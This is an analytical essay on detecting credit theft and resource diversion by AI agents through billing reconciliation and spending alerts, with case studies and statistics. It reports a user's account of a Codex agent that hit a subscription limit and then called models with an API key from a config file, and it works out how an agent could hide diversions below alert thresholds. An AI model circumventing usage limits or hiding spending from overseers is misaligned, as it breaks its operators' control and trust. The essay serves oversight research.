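Accounting records helped expose a computer intruder at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in August 1986. The lab's accounting program could not balance its books because someone had added an account with no billing address. The error was 75 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how staff then caught someone trying to alter the accounting records and spent most of a year tracing the intruder, who tried to enter about 450 computers and got into more than 30.

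The laboratory noticed a 75-cent discrepancy because its program checked that the books balanced exactly. A tolerance of 5 per cent would presumably have let the error through. Other victims also had evidence but didn't act on it. A defence contractor's telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls that the intruder had made through its modems, and its records showed that the attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed them. The intruder also switched off accounting wherever possible.

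In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a Codex user reports that an agent got around a usage limit. This is one user's account, and OpenAI staff have said only that they are reviewing it. The user had divided an image and video job among ten Codex sessions. One session used up its subscription allowance, then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's models using a key from the application's configuration file. In one day, the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453.

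These calls did not appear in Codex's own request log, because the scripts ran as separate programs. The user found them on the billing dashboard. Comparing the log with the subscription's records would probably have revealed nothing, since the charges were on a different bill. The user needed to check every key the agent could reach, including keys nobody had meant it to use.

The user couldn't tell from the bills how much of Google's charge came from the agent, because the scripts also used a Google Gemini key shared with the user's live application. The $453 was easy to notice because the user had not planned to use the paid service for this job. At a firm that uses a billion tokens a day, 62.2 million tokens would be about 6 per cent of the total, which would count as agreement under LiteLLM's rule of thumb.

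### METR's stolen credits

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, failed to notice a much larger theft from itself. METR (2026) disclosed that in March outside attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which they used for three weeks. They used about $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had given METR for free. An agent revealed the key when an attacker asked for it, but none of METR's own agents stole the credits.

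METR gives three reasons for not noticing. Its staff were used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens and to rate-limit errors that often meant nothing. Its usage dashboard didn't show all users which requests had hit those limits. Because the credits were free, there was no natural ceiling on spending, and METR had no way at the time to set a limit on a key with free credits.

A theft is much easier to notice when the usual bill is small. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month. After someone compromised their key, their bill for two days of use was $82,314.

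METR's loss averaged about $28,600 a day. Suppose an organisation's daily use varies around a stable average with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of $20,000. The theft would raise each day's use by only 1.4 standard deviations. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* describes alerts at 2 and 3 standard deviations, so a typical day of theft would not trigger either. But if the days vary independently, a steady extra amount *d* stands out more over *n* days, by

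*d*√*n* / *σ*

where *σ* is the daily standard deviation. After a week, the theft would be 3.8 standard deviations above normal.

METR's use probably isn't that regular, because a large evaluation can raise it for days or weeks. Staff recognised the problem three weeks late, when they realised that the increase didn't come from any evaluation. In effect, they reconciled the provider's total with a list of known work. The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on people to notice a high total, but weaker evidence against reconciliation, because METR wasn't doing it routinely.

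METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and begun monitoring the keys for unusual use. It has also worked to remove meaningless alerts, made its credentials expire sooner, and clarified its rules about putting them on machines it doesn't control.

### How much honest costs vary

Reconciliation can't reveal when an agent does extra work under its own name. To detect that, an overseer has to know roughly how many credits the job should have used.

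Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how much such costs vary. They gave eight models 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests for checking the repairs. All the models used the same harness and attempted each task four times, for 16,000 runs in total. Runs of the same task differed by up to thirty times in the tokens they used, a figure Smith (2026) repeated in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, published in a Stanford newsletter in May. But on average, the most expensive of a model's four runs at a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

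An agent can hide a lot of unrelated spending even when the cost of honest runs varies only twofold. If honest runs of a job cost between $1 and $2, an agent could finish the job for $1.20 and spend 40 cents on something else, and its total of $1.60 would still look ordinary.

Bai and colleagues also found that the more expensive runs tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly, with little or no gain in accuracy. Many alerts about costly runs would therefore be caused by confused agents, like the loops in Khan's catalogue.

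A forecast of each job's token use would help, but models predict their own use poorly. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, which corresponds to about 15 per cent of the variation. They also consistently predicted too little, so an alert based on their forecasts would flag many honest runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task. An operator who runs the same job hundreds of times could use past costs instead.

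Total spending across many runs varies less, relative to its size, than spending on a single run, but it can hide rare cases of diversion. Suppose 10,000 runs with no diversion cost $2 each on average, with a standard deviation of $1. If their costs vary independently, the $20,000 total has a standard deviation of $100. If agents diverted 10 cents in every run, the extra $1,000 would be obvious to anyone who knew the usual average, but if they diverted $2 in each of ten runs, the extra $20 would be too small to detect in the total.

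Thieves can also limit their use of stolen accounts so that victims are less likely to notice it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a criminal tool that runs hacking agents on stolen keys and lets the buyer set a budget cap. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reports that people who share stolen access spread the use over many accounts, so that no victim's bill rises enough to cause alarm. Both reports concern human thieves, so they don't show that agents would hide their spending on their own initiative.

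### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs divert resources, and an alert catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990. On average it flags 9.9 diverting runs and 99.9 honest ones, so the share of flags that are right is

9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9 per cent

or about one in eleven.

Such an alert would still help people choose which actions and transcripts to review, because the roughly 110 flagged runs would include nearly all the diversions.

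But an alert based on spending alone is unlikely to be this good. The same runs cost $2 on average, with a standard deviation of $1. If their costs follow a bell curve, the operator has to set the alert at about $4.33 to flag only 1 per cent of honest runs. How many diversions the alert catches then depends on their size.

| Amount diverted per run | Diverting runs caught | Flags that are right |
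|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9% | 1 in 109 |
| $2 | 37% | 1 in 28 |
| $3 | 75% | 1 in 14 |
| $4.65 | 99% | 1 in 11 |

An agent would have to divert more than twice the normal cost of its job before the alert had a 99 per cent chance of catching it. Detection would probably be harder with real costs, because Bai and colleagues found a long tail of very expensive tasks. Separate alerts for each type of job would help, though the most expensive tasks also varied most from run to run.

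Matching individual requests on the provider's bill to the operator's log avoids much of this problem. A request with no counterpart in the log is suspicious whatever it cost, so normal variation in the cost of a job doesn't matter. Gaps in logging would still cause false alarms, but an operator can fix the gaps. Spending records are therefore likely to be much more useful for finding agents that use unrecorded keys than for finding known agents that do a little extra work.

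### A test that could settle the disagreement

The evidence on both sides comes mostly from individual cases, and nobody seems to have published detection rates for spending records in realistic conditions. An operator could measure these rates by having an outside team plant known diversions of credits in a month of real work, without telling the staff who handle alerts which runs were affected.

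The diversions could be harmless, such as pointless calculations, but they should vary in size and in how the agents pay for them. Some agents would do the extra work under their own identifiers, while others would use a forgotten key or an account with a provider that isn't on the operator's list. The operator would then test spending alerts, reconciliation and behavioural monitoring separately on the same runs. For each method, it would publish the share of diversions caught, the number of false alarms per 10,000 honest runs, and how long detection took.

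A similar test exists for records of agents' actions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a language model auditing agents on the OpenAgentSafety benchmark had a detection rate of 81.5 per cent. The rate fell to 37 per cent when simple rules decided which actions to audit, and rose to 72.8 per cent after the rules and the auditor's instructions were tuned. A test of spending records could likewise show how much detection an operator loses by choosing the cheaper check.

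To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a method misses fewer than 1 per cent of diversions, an operator would need to plant roughly 300 and
have the method catch them all. A method that misses 1 per cent would still catch 300 in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The operator would need to repeat the test for each size and route of diversion.

Budget advocates would have a strong case if staff could use the accounts to detect most diversions worth a tenth of a job's cost, without getting more false alarms than they could check. If the accounts revealed only diversions that doubled the cost, operators would have to rely on monitoring to find smaller ones. The outside team should also simulate harm that costs almost nothing, such as deleting a decoy database, because a test limited to expensive misuse would be biased in favour of the accounts.

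Planted diversions might be easier to find than real ones, since a thief or an agent that knew the alert thresholds could stay below them. To test this, part of the outside team could see the thresholds and try to avoid them. Some flagged runs that nobody planted could be real diversions, so staff would have to investigate each one before counting it as a false alarm.
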